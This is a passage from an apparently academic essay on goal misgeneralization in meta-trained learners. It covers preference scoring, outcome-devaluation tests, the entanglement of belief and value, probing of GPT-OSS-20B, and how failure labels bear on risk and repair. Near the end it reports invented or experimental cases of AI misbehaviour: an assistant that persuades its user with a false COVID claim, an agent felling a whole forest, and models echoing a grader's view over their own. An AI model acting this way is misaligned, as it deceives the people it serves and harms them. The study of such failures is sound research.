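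The wall test is more informative when the learner has memory. An evaluator could meta-train a learner on sequences of levels and make the wall permeable in the last ten. A learner that uses evidence should stop going through the wall after finding nothing on the other side several times.

### One score per object

A preference between two objects is only one data point. If a learner has a stable objective, its choices should also be consistent with one another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents had one goal each, and the other 96 started as copies of those twelve and were then trained on a second goal.

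Each agent then faced every pair that can be made from 24 objects, some with a color or shape it had never met. That gives 276 test environments, and the researchers ran 100 episodes in each. They summarized an agent's choices with one score per object, using the Elo system from chess. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability of choosing $A$ is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

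A 200-point gap between two objects' scores predicts that the agent will choose the higher-scored one 76% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which an agent prefers a cross to a ring, a ring to a diamond and a diamond to a cross, so accurate predictions are evidence that the agent's preferences are consistent.

The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of held-out pairs, averaged over a larger set of 298 agents that includes some trained with distracting objects in the maze. The average excludes pairs where the two choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Excluding these near-ties raises the figure, but it wouldn't make an aimless agent look consistent. Such an agent would still show a gap that large in roughly a third of pairs by luck,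 and the scores would predict the direction of the gap no better than chance.

The two-stage agents kept preferences from their first stage of training. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. This makes sense because the second stage never penalized an interest in blue diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

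Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from the training history alone. Let $\phi$ be the list of features of the training goal, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others, and let $K$ be a fitted table of how similarly the agents treat each pair of features. If every value starts at zero and training runs to completion, another object $\phi'$ ends up with this share of the goal's value:

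$$\frac{v(\phi')}{v(\phi)} = \frac{\phi'^{\top} K \phi}{\phi^{\top} K \phi}.$$

In the fitted table, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond 29%. The agent should therefore favor crosses over red objects, as the real agent did. Across all the agents, the full model correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last training goal. A version fitted only to agents with one goal still predicted the two-stage agents' preferences better than the alternatives did.

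A prediction made from the training history is valuable for classifying failures. An evaluator can find an objective to fit any behavior after the fact, but one who names the objective before the test can't tailor it to the result.

An agent can choose consistently without having an objective, which weakens this test. For example, an agent that steers toward whatever most strongly activates its visual filters would also have a stable ranking. Langosco and colleagues saw behavior that may be an example of this in their version of the game with keys and chests, where the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The results also depend on the setup. Shape generally mattered more than color in Brown and Young's mazes, the reverse of the result in the gem test. They used one network design and one seed per agent, although the large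 number of related agents partly makes up for the single seeds.

A learned learner's scores could change with its memory, so an evaluator should measure them first from a blank memory and again after short runs of mazes that reward different objects, such as the blue diamond or the red cross. After each run, the evaluator should save the memory and restore it before every scored choice. If the scores barely change between runs, the preference is in the weights, but if they follow the recent rewards, the learner is adapting to the task. To repeat the retraining experiment, the evaluator would meta-train the learner on one family of goals and then another, and score it from a blank memory. Rewarding two objects in turn within a single episode would test a separate kind of persistence, which resetting the memory should remove.

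### Changing what an outcome is worth

None of these tests distinguishes well between pursuing an outcome and repeating a routine that used to produce it. Psychologists test for this in animals with outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever food in one group and to the free food in the other. Finally, they let the rats press the lever without delivering any food. The rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less.

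Each part of the procedure rules out another explanation for reduced pressing. As *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, the food loses its value away from the lever, so the rat never experiences pressing followed by something unpleasant. The final test withholds food, so the rat can't learn that association during the test either. The control group also acquires an aversion, so general sickness can't explain the difference. A rat that presses less must be connecting the lever with the food and the food with its new value.

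*Predictive representations* (2024) gives the usual computational account of the two results. A model-based controller stores the outcome an action leads to and uses that outcome's current value. A model-free controller stores how much reward the action has produced, and must take the action again to revise that estimate. It therefore keeps acting as before when the outcome loses its value, which psychologists call a habit.

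Following a fixed routine is a third possibility, besides lost competence and a wrong objective. An agent may carry out such a routine flawlessly without adjusting its actions to bring about any outcome. The agents-and-devices measure would probably classify this agent as a device and its failure as one of capability, as with the memorized path in the gridworld test. That classification is fair if the routine breaks down, as it did there, but less helpful if the agent gets through a whole CoinRun level by running right and jumping. Following a guide could also be a routine, and the tests of MEDAL-ADR don't rule that out.

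The devaluation test can mislead, partly because its result may differ between actions. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform a lever press and a chain pull in sequence, in either order, for a sugar solution. They then made some of the rats ill right after a session. The next day, these rats performed the second action less than the others did, but not the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness cut back on the first action too. A researcher who had measured only the first action might have called it a habit, when the rats just hadn't yet experienced the sugar as unpleasant.

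Weak devaluation causes a similar error. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that some people classified as acting from habit were still pursuing the outcome, since they rated the supposedly devalued reward as more appealing than others did. In one study it describes, smokers who had just smoked their fill kept responding for cigarettes because they knew they would want them later.

An evaluator also can't assume that a heavily trained learner is acting out of habit. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, animals are sensitive to devaluation after moderate training and lose that sensitivity with overtraining. But in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that rats' goal-directed control appeared to grow with more training when rewards depended on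 the number of presses. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits in people.

### Devaluation for a learned learner

Published devaluation tests of meta-trained agents are hard to find, if any exist. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* simulated a devaluation test on a reinforcement learning model of animal behavior. The simulated animal earned 1 point by pressing a lever and then visiting the food tray, until the food's value changed to −1. But the model's designers specified how it learned, so it was not a learned learner.

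The agents from the coin and maze experiments couldn't take the test as it stands. With no memory and frozen weights, they have no way of learning that an outcome has changed in value. A learned learner can do this within an episode. Suppose its training episodes contain two levers that deliver apples and pears. Which lever delivers which fruit varies, and so does the value of each fruit, sometimes changing partway through. At test, with the weights frozen, the evaluator could run three phases:

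- The learner presses the levers freely. The left one gives apples worth 1 point and the right one gives pears worth half a point, so a competent learner settles on the left lever.
- The levers disappear and both fruits arrive free. Apples now cost a point each. In a control run, pears cost a point instead.
- The levers return, but the learner no longer receives the fruit or any information about reward. The evaluator records which lever it presses first.

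Two additions make the result easier to interpret. Before returning the levers, the evaluator can let the learner choose between an apple and a pear to check that the devaluation worked. In a separate run, where apples keep their value, the evaluator can swap which fruit each lever delivers while the learner watches a bot press them. This tests what the learner knows about the link between action and outcome. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* sets out the same two requirements for animals, with sensitivity to the action-outcome link standing for belief and sensitivity to the outcome's value standing for desire.

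| Learner | Free choice once apples cost a point | Lever once apples cost a point | Lever after the fruits swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues reward | Pear | Right | Right |
| Pursues apples for their own sake | Apple | Left | Right |
| Repeats a fixed routine of pressing left | Pear | Left | Left |
| Can't use the new evidence | Apple | Left | Left |

Each row is different, so in principle the design separates a wrong objective from a routine and from a loss of in-context adaptation. If the lever test after devaluation were the only test, the last three rows would look identical. Real learners may not fit these patterns so neatly. For example, a learner that pursues apples might also fail to follow the swap, and would then look like the learner that can't use new evidence.

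Some parts of the test are easier with a network than with an animal. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse took the test in both the valued and the devalued condition, and the researchers varied the order between mice. An evaluator can copy the network's memory after the first phase and run both conditions from the same starting point, so order doesn't matter.

Withholding the reward is harder because the bandit network receives its last reward as an input at every step. A run of zeros would be evidence that the lever had stopped giving rewards, and removing the input might put the network in a situation it never encountered in training. For these reasons, only the first press should count, and meta-training should include stretches where the reward is hidden. The learner also needs enough free fruit to overcome its earlier experience of apples, and the evaluator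 should fix that amount in advance.

The fruit swap also calls for some caution. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that a related test, which makes an action prevent the reward, did not detect habit induction in people. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that devaluation and a test that reassigns the correct responses gave different results in people. If the devaluation and swap results conflict for a learned learner, the evaluator should report both and leave the failure unclassified.

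A routine could form in the weights during meta-training, so that the learner presses left whenever it sees levers, or it could form within an episode, after hundreds of presses on the same lever. Varying the length of the first phase would help separate these cases. If the learner responds to devaluation after 10 presses but not after 500, its memory is involved, though context inertia could produce the same result. The free choice between fruits would help distinguish a routine from context inertia, because a learner that refuses the apple but still presses left has registered the change in value without using it to choose a lever.

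## When the learner has to infer the objective from context

A learned learner can have goals at two levels. Meta-training builds a general rule into its weights, such as "find out what gives reward and pursue it". During an episode, the learner applies this rule to what it has seen and settles on a more specific objective, such as reaching yellow objects. This objective exists only in memory, so resetting the memory erases it but leaves the rule intact.

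An invented version of the maze test shows how the two can differ. Suppose 80% of training episodes reward objects of one color and 20% reward objects of one shape. There are as many colors as shapes, and all of them are equally common. At test, the designers want the learner to reach lines. Each of the first five mazes contains only a yellow line, and the learner gets a reward for reaching it. "Yellow" and "line" explain the rewards equally well, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favor of yellow. In the sixth maze, which contains a yellow gem and a red line, the learner takes the shortest path to the gem.

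The learner competently pursues the wrong objective, although it has the right general rule and has reasoned correctly from its training. Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on whether we judge the objective in its memory, which is wrong, or the rule in its weights, which is what the designers wanted.

Giving the learner more evidence will often show where the error lies. When the gem brings no reward, this learner can rule out yellow, and it will go for lines in the seventh maze. If its rule were to follow a partner, as MEDAL-ADR's may be, more evidence would only help it follow more accurately. But a rule can also be wrong in a way that the learner's choices never reveal, which happens when the learner values success more in some tasks than in others.

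### Probability times value

Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that the learner gives to task $\theta$, and let $u(\theta)$ be the value it places on success there. Let $S_\theta(\pi)$ be the success that strategy $\pi$ can expect in that task. A learner that maximizes expected value chooses the strategy with the highest

$$V(\pi) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, u(\theta)\, S_\theta(\pi).$$

After a history $h$, Bayes' rule replaces $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta)P(h \mid \theta)/P(h)$, which gives

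$$V(\pi \mid h) = \frac{1}{P(h)} \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, u(\theta)\, P(h \mid \theta)\, S_\theta(\pi \mid h).$$

The factor $1/P(h)$ is the same for every strategy, so it doesn't affect the choice. The likelihood $P(h \mid \theta)$ depends only on how the task works. Probability and value therefore affect the choice only through their product, and two learners with the same product for every task will make the same choices after every history.

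A bandit has two arms and two possible tasks. In task 1, arm 1 succeeds on 90% of pulls and arm 2 on 10%. In task 2, these rates are swapped. Learner A assigns task 1 nine times the probability of task 2 and gives success equal weight in both. Learner B assigns the tasks equal probability but gives success in task 1 nine times as much weight as success in task 2.

Each time arm 1 fails, the odds of task 1 fall by a factor of 9, because a failure has a 10% chance in task 1 and a 90% chance in task 2. Each payout from arm 1 raises the odds by the same factor. Arm 2 gives the same information in reverse, so neither learner needs to explore, and each simply pulls the arm with more weight behind it. What matters is the net number of failures of arm 1, which is its failures minus its payouts:

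| Net failures of arm 1 | A's probability of task 1 | B's probability of task 1 | Weight of task 1 to task 2, for both | Choice, for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 9 to 1 | Arm 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1 to 1 | Either |
| 2 | 10% | 1.2% | 1 to 9 | Arm 2 |

The learners never agree about which task they are in, but they always make the same choices if they break ties the same way. After one net failure, Learner B is 90% sure that arm 2 is better, but it is still indifferent between the arms because it values a payout in task 1 much more.

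If the test is task 2, both learners waste the same early pulls on arm 1. Nothing in their choices would justify labeling the failures differently, with A misjudging the task and B having the wrong objective. Varying the evidence doesn't distinguish them either, since both respond to it identically.

The same ambiguity arises in meta-training, which selects for average reward. A designer can make task 1 count nine times as much by using it in nine times as many episodes, or by giving nine points for each success instead of one. If the network's input shows only whether each pull succeeded, the same strategy is optimal either way. The two methods may therefore produce identical networks, even though the designer knows which one they used.

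The result holds only if the learner cannot change which task it is in and the extra value multiplies success by a constant. A fixed bonus for being in a particular task makes no difference, because the learner's choices cannot affect it.

### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists met this problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. They call it state-dependent utility, because the value of a payoff depends on how the world turns out. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose paralyzed husband may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she might value money more if he recovers. If each dollar would then be worth nine times as much to her,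 her indifference means she thinks he has a 50% chance. Her two possible beliefs match those of Learners A and B.

In general, an observer can replace a belief $p$ with any other belief $\tilde{p}$ that gives every state a positive probability, multiply the utilities in each state by $p/\tilde{p}$, and predict exactly the same choices. Tsakas notes that this doesn't affect predictions of which insurance the woman will buy. It matters if the observer wants to use her belief for something else, such as predicting whether she will book a vacation for next summer.

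Leonard Savage, who founded much of this theory, conceded in a letter that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better came along. The usual workaround is to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. An evaluator who assumed this about learned learners would blame all such failures on belief, while one who assumed that every learner had learned the true task frequencies would blame them on value. Either assumption would make the labels consistent, but only because the evaluator had decided in advance whether to blame belief or value.

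Some kinds of state-dependent value do show up in choices. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a Mr. Smith who gives his wife's operation a 50% chance of success. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and a payoff of $x$ will be worth only $\sqrt{x}$ to him. Suppose he can bet on the operation failing, or on another event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if the operation succeeds. He prefers to bet on the 10% event when the prize is 100 (an expected value to him of 10 against 5), but on failure when the prize is 9 (1.5 against 0.9).

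If his utility didn't depend on the operation's outcome, changing the prize could not reverse his preference. An evaluator can look for similar reversals by varying the size of a learner's rewards. If none appear, a constant multiplier like Learner B's is still possible.

The learners discussed so far choose perfectly given their beliefs and values. Without that assumption, we can infer even less from behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behavior as the output of a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. A learner that keeps pulling arm 1 may be good at getting what it wants, or it may want the opposite and be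 consistently bad at getting it.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reversing both the planner and the reward barely changes the length of the description, and that the shortest descriptions include useless ones, such as a reward of zero paired with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. Their argument is partly informal, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring length.

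Their remedy is to add an assumption about the planner or the reward that cannot be learned from observation alone. The agents-and-devices definition makes such an assumption by modelling an agent as taking the best action with some constant probability.

### Ignorance and indifference

Suppose there is also a third arm, which pays out on 10% of pulls in tasks 1 and 2. The learner is tested on a new task 3, where arm 3 pays out on 90% of pulls and the other two on 10%. It starts by giving tasks 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each and task 3 a probability of zero. Arm 1 usually fails, which raises the learner's probability for task 2, so it switches to arm 2. Arm 2 usually fails too, which eventually sends it back to arm 1. It keeps switching between them for the whole episode and never tries arm 3, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

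Another learner gives task 3 a reasonable probability but places no value on success there. After a few failures, the learner becomes almost certain that arm 3 is the good one, but task 3 has no weight in its choices. If it treats the other two tasks as the first learner does, it will go back and forth in exactly the same way.

Baccelli describes a human counterpart, an election expert who believes that a candidate she loathes will win. If he won, she would be too upset to care about any payoff, so her bets look like those of someone certain he will lose.

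Evidence can't raise a weight of exactly zero, but it can raise a very small one. If the first learner gave task 3 one chance in a million, pulling each of the other arms six times without a payout would make task 3 the most likely task. So when a learner persists in a mistake, the evaluator can conclude that the right task has almost no weight or that the network can't use the evidence. The evaluator can't tell from the persistence alone whether a low weight comes from ignorance or indifference.

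### A known goal and an unknown belief

Even if an observer knows a system's objective, its behavior in training may not determine what it will do after a shift. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease.

The patients fall into five equally common hidden types. Two types have blood pressure at level 1, and the other three are at level 0. The system then has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which puts everyone at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything observed in training, but disagree about how often each treatment works after the shift:

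| World model | Treatment 0, in training | Treatment 1, in training | Treatment 0, with second drug | Treatment 1, with second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The disagreement is about the three types that are normally at level 0, since no one has seen how they respond at level 1. A system with the first model will choose treatment 1, and a system with the second will choose treatment 0. If the first model is true, the second system will consistently give patients the treatment that works 20% of the time instead of the one that works 80%. That system has the right goal and a false belief about a situation it never encountered, though its behavior could look like the result of a wrong goal.

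How much the training behavior reveals depends on how well training covered the new situation. Let $\Delta$ be the system's estimate of how much better treatment 1 is once everyone is at level 1. In training, 40% of all patients were at level 1 and would respond to treatment 1, and 20% were at level 1 and would respond to treatment 0, a difference of 0.2. The 60% of patients at level 0 could tip the comparison fully either way, so

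$$0.2 - 0.6 \leq \Delta \leq 0.2 + 0.6.$$

The range runs from −0.4 to 0.8, which includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of training patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates among them, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55, and the system would have to choose treatment 1.

These bounds assume that the system knows the effects of each treatment in the training population, an assumption Bellot and colleagues call grounding. They also assume that the system chooses whatever its model rates highest, and that the observer can see the utility it maximizes. Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. For example, if the system's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, the range becomes −0.55 to 0.88.

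If the system instead pursues a proxy that registers at least 90% of real successes, $\Delta$ could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. Without assuming how the proxy relates to real success, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Friedl and colleagues object that this analysis covers only proxies that stay correlated with the true utility after a shift. But in the medical example, the correlation only has to hold in training.

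A learned learner should be easier to predict in some respects, because meta-training provides many environments, and Bellot and colleagues show that grounding in several environments tightens the bounds. A learned learner could also see how its first few patients respond and correct a false model, provided its task prior doesn't rule out a better one. The medical example doesn't include this feedback.

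### Goal failure, capability failure or neither

One answer is to call these cases goal failures, because the learner coherently pursues the wrong objective. The proxy checks in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* already work this way, because they detect whether a policy pursues the proxy, not why. This makes sense if the purpose is to predict behavior, since "get payouts in task 1" predicts Learner A's early pulls as well as it predicts Learner B's. If the learner will receive no more feedback, a mistaken inference can also do as much harm as a misplaced value.

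There is also a good case for calling these failures capability failures, since working out the task is the main skill a learned learner is supposed to have. If a doctor misdiagnoses a patient and then flawlessly treats the wrong disease, we call that a medical error and wouldn't say the doctor had the wrong goal. The maze learner is similar, because it would go to the red line if someone told it the task, and it corrects itself as soon as the gem brings no reward.

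But the learner's inference was sound by the standards of its training. With odds of 4 to 1 on yellow, the gem was the right choice, and a learner that preferred the line would have done worse in training on average. The failure came from the designers' choice of tasks, so incompetence is the wrong label for it.

A third option is to replace the two labels with finer ones. The word "misgeneralization" suggests that one way of generalizing was naturally correct, although the five yellow lines supported two. But it may mean only that the learner didn't do what its designer intended, as when a programmer says her software did the wrong thing. The more serious problem is that the word can cover failures with different remedies.

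A system that made people happy throughout training might be pursuing a concept of happiness that matches the usual one in ordinary cases but also counts people drugged into bliss. Or it might have several unrelated aims that together led it to make people happy in training but would no longer do so under new conditions. Correcting its concept of happiness would fix the first problem but not the second.

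The drugging case may not be goal misgeneralization. If the training reward would also have been high for drugged people, the reward was wrong and the system learned it correctly. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help either. A more capable system would know better what people mean by happiness, which improves $p$, but it might still not value happiness in that sense, which depends on $u$.

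Finer labels for a learned learner's failures could separate a bad task prior, a failure to use evidence, a misplaced value and a failure to carry out the chosen task. Engineers would then know where to look for the fault. But evaluators often couldn't apply these labels, because they can't tell a bad prior from a misplaced value by the learner's choices alone. In such cases, it is more accurate to report the product of the prior and the value, for example that the learner gives task 1 nine times the weight of task 2, and to say that the cause is unknown.

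### When one misjudgment causes both failures

Some planning agents generate possible target states and choose which to pursue. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) investigates what happens when the generator proposes a target that the agent can't reach. An agent that accepts such a target may behave erratically while trying to reach it.

Suppose such an agent keeps heading for a locked door. Its choice of target looks like a wrong goal and its lack of progress looks like incompetence, but both result from misjudging what is feasible. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* argues that reducing such misjudgments reduces both capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization. This is a strong argument for finer labels, because "misjudged feasibility" identifies the fault, while either standard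 label would miss half of its effects.

For an outside observer, the locked door raises the same problem as the bandit. An agent that ranks targets by their chance of success times their value may overestimate its chance of getting through the door or the value of what lies behind it.

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues add a separate evaluator that estimates whether each target is feasible and rejects those that aren't. The evaluator learns from both the agent's experience and the generator's proposals, so its training can include targets that the agent never reaches. In controlled experiments, it significantly reduced delusional behavior and improved the performance of several existing kinds of agent, without changing the agents or their generators.

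### Asking for predictions separately

Learners A and B make the same choices, but they should make different predictions. Before the first pull, A's predicted probability of a payout from arm 1 is 82%, and B's is 50%. If the network has a separate output for predicting payouts, an evaluator can use it to tell the two apart.

But rewarding the learner for accurate predictions can distort them. Tsakas shows this for the quadratic scoring rule, a standard way of paying people for forecasts. If money is worth more to someone in one state than in another, the odds they report are their true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two values. Learner B's true odds on task 1 are 1 to 1, so it would report 9 to 1, as Learner A would.

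Training the prediction output on its own error, outside the reward, avoids this distortion but has other problems. If an evaluator adds the output after meta-training and trains it on episodes where both tasks are equally common, the output will start at 50% for both learners, because it has learned the evaluator's task frequencies. If the output trains alongside the network from the start, it can learn the right frequencies, but the part of the network that chooses actions may not use them.

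Tsakas proposes asking instead about a "proxy", which here has nothing to do with proxy goals. The proxy must be correlated with the state, but the person must not care about it once they know the state. For the bandit, the proxy could be a fair coin that the evaluator tosses before each episode. If it lands heads, the episode will be task 1, and if it lands tails, the task is random as usual. The learner bets on how the coin landed without seeing it, and the bets count only if the episode turns out to be task 1.

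A payoff in task 1 is worth the same to the learner whichever way the coin landed, so Learner B's factor of 9 applies to every bet and cancels out. If $q$ is the learner's usual probability of task 1, the chance of heads given task 1 is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5q} = \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

That is 53% for Learner A and 67% for Learner B, so their bets should differ. The method works because the coin's probability is known and the same for both learners. Tsakas developed the method for people. A learned learner would need meta-training on such coins, so designers would have to plan for the test beforehand.

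An evaluator can also ask a language model directly what task it thinks it is doing, but training shapes the answer too. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a grader makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, any model that answers optimally by the grader's standards will give the grader's opinion instead of its own best guess. This can happen even when the grader makes no mistakes in training, as with the model that learned to judge code from an engineer's labels.

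### Looking for the belief inside the network

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs in the internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid, one step at a time, with the whole map given as text in its prompt. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and ranged from open floor to dense mazes. The researchers used ten random grids for each of 30 combinations of size and density, and ran the model ten times on each.

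The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and denser. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. But in mazes with a key and no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went toward the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. We can't tell from the behavior whether the model expected the key to be useful or was drawn to it regardless, so probability and value are again hard to separate.

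To find out what map the model was using, the researchers used probes, which are small networks trained to read information from another network's activations. The better type of probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. The positions it predicted for the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

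The 57.9% may be too high. On an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would count as correct moves even on an unrelated map. The share was highest on sparse grids (88%) and lowest in the densest mazes (37%), where fewer moves can be right. Overall, the model's moves also matched the decoded map slightly less often (82.5%) than they matched the real map (about 87%).

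It is also unclear whether the model acts on the map that the probe reads. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the grid text or just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer at the kind of position where the probes read the map had no effect.

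Probe accuracy also depends on when the evaluator probes the model. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. An evaluator should therefore probe for beliefs before the reasoning and for the intended action after it.

The study is only indirect evidence about task inference, because the model could see the whole grid and its prompt stated the goal. Arghal and colleagues chose this setup partly because language-model agents, including frontier models, did poorly on partially visible grids.

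In a learned learner, a probe might find nothing that separates belief from value. Learners A and B need to remember only the net number of failures of arm 1, and a probe could find the same count in both. A network can learn from training when to switch arms without computing a probability or a value. If so, there may be no fact about whether its belief or its value is wrong, and the choice between the labels is a matter of convention. A probe is more likely to separate the two in a network that also has to predict payouts, or that makes many kinds of decision from the same belief, because such a network is more likely to represent the probability separately.

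## What the label changes for risk and repair

An evaluator may not be able to tell a bad task prior from a misplaced value, but the difference matters for predicting how bad later failures could be and which repairs are likely to work. It doesn't change the harm already done, since a patient who gets the treatment that works 20% of the time is no better off if the system had the right goal.

### How far a failure can go

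*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than lost competence, because an agent that keeps its capabilities can use them to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while an incompetent agent risks only accidents. In a small-scale example, MEDAL-ADR followed the bad guide and scored far below random movement.

The strength of this argument depends on how many steps lie between the system and a disaster. Suppose a disaster takes one specific sequence of 20 moves, with four options at each move. An agent that moves at random has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of completing the sequence, while a competent agent whose objective leads to the disaster will complete it almost every time. But if the disaster is a single move away, the random agent has a one-in-four chance of causing it on its first move, which is why an incompetent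 system that controls a drug pump can kill someone.

Some harms require competence. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that schedules Alice's social life. She always met her friends in restaurants, so it learned to book restaurants. When a pandemic starts and she asks for a video call, it persuades her to meet at a restaurant by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. An incompetent assistant might book the wrong day, but it wouldn't come up with a persuasive lie. The example is invented, so it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. Many wrong objectives are also harmless. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it only loses its reward.

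Shah and colleagues also describe a chain of failures that incompetence could start as easily as a wrong objective could, so the danger doesn't depend much on the label. When many powerful AI systems are in use, a change in something that stayed constant throughout training could make a few of them fail. Those failures would make the world less like the other systems' training data, and those systems might then fail too.

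### A better planner with a biased reward model

Greater competence may also make a goal failure worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue this in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, using a planning agent with two learned models. Its transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts the reward in a given state. The agent considers many sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, and acts on the one with the highest total predicted reward.

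After a distribution shift, an agent with a poor transition model makes plans that don't lead where it expects. This is capability misgeneralization, and improving the transition model should reduce it. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model makes the agent more reliable at reaching the wrong states. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann conclude that measures which usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful in that case.

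Whether they are ineffective or harmful depends on what the wrong states are worth. Suppose the agent reaches its chosen destination with probability $q$ and otherwise ends up somewhere worth nothing. If the destination is worth $v$ to the designers, they can expect $qv$:

| Destination the reward model prefers | Worth to the designers | Expected value at $q = 0.5$ | Expected value at $q = 0.9$ |
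|---|---|---|---|
| The intended one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A less useful one | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| A useless one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A harmful one | −1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

Better planning makes things worse only in the last row. In the second row it even helps, despite the bias.

The tree-chopping agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* did more harm as it became more competent. Early in training it was too clumsy to threaten the forest, but once it became skilled it cut down every tree. Continued training eventually corrected the behavior because the agent was still learning from its rewards, which an agent with frozen weights could not do.

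Unlike this planner, a learned learner may build part of its reward model from context, by working out during the episode what earns reward. Better inference could correct that part. The planning argument therefore applies mainly to what the learner can't revise within an episode, such as an objective of following a guide, if meta-training has fixed that objective in its weights.

### Which repairs should work

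The label is more useful for choosing a repair if it separates mistaken task inference from a wrong objective fixed in the weights. The table gives the expected response to four kinds of repair:

| Failure | More capability | More evidence in context | Explicit instruction | Retraining on more varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost competence | Helps (evidence, from standard benchmarks) | Little help if the learner already knows the task (conjecture) | Little help (evidence, from robot tasks) | Helps (evidence, from video games) |
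| Mistaken task inference | Helps if it improves inference (conjecture) | Helps unless the prior nearly rules out the task (proof for idealized learners) | Helps (evidence, from language models) | Helps by changing the task prior (evidence, from bandits) |
| Wrong fixed objective | No help, or harm (evidence from one gridworld, otherwise conjecture) | No help (conjecture) | No help (conjecture) | Helps if the tasks separate the objective from the proxy (evidence, from newly trained agents) |

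No one has tested a whole row on a single learned learner. The evidence for lost competence comes from several kinds of system. Larger language models make fewer errors, but on benchmarks that don't involve a deliberate shift. In ICLWorld, GPT-6 Astra failed most robot tasks even when told the rule. Langosco and colleagues note that game-playing agents trained with too little variety tend to memorize sequences of actions, which fail in new levels.

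When the failure is mistaken inference, the training tasks matter. Bandit networks trained only on linked levers did worse on independent ones. The proof by Tong and colleagues that examples eventually outweigh the prior applies to idealized Bayesian learners whose training included the task, not to tasks the prior leaves out.

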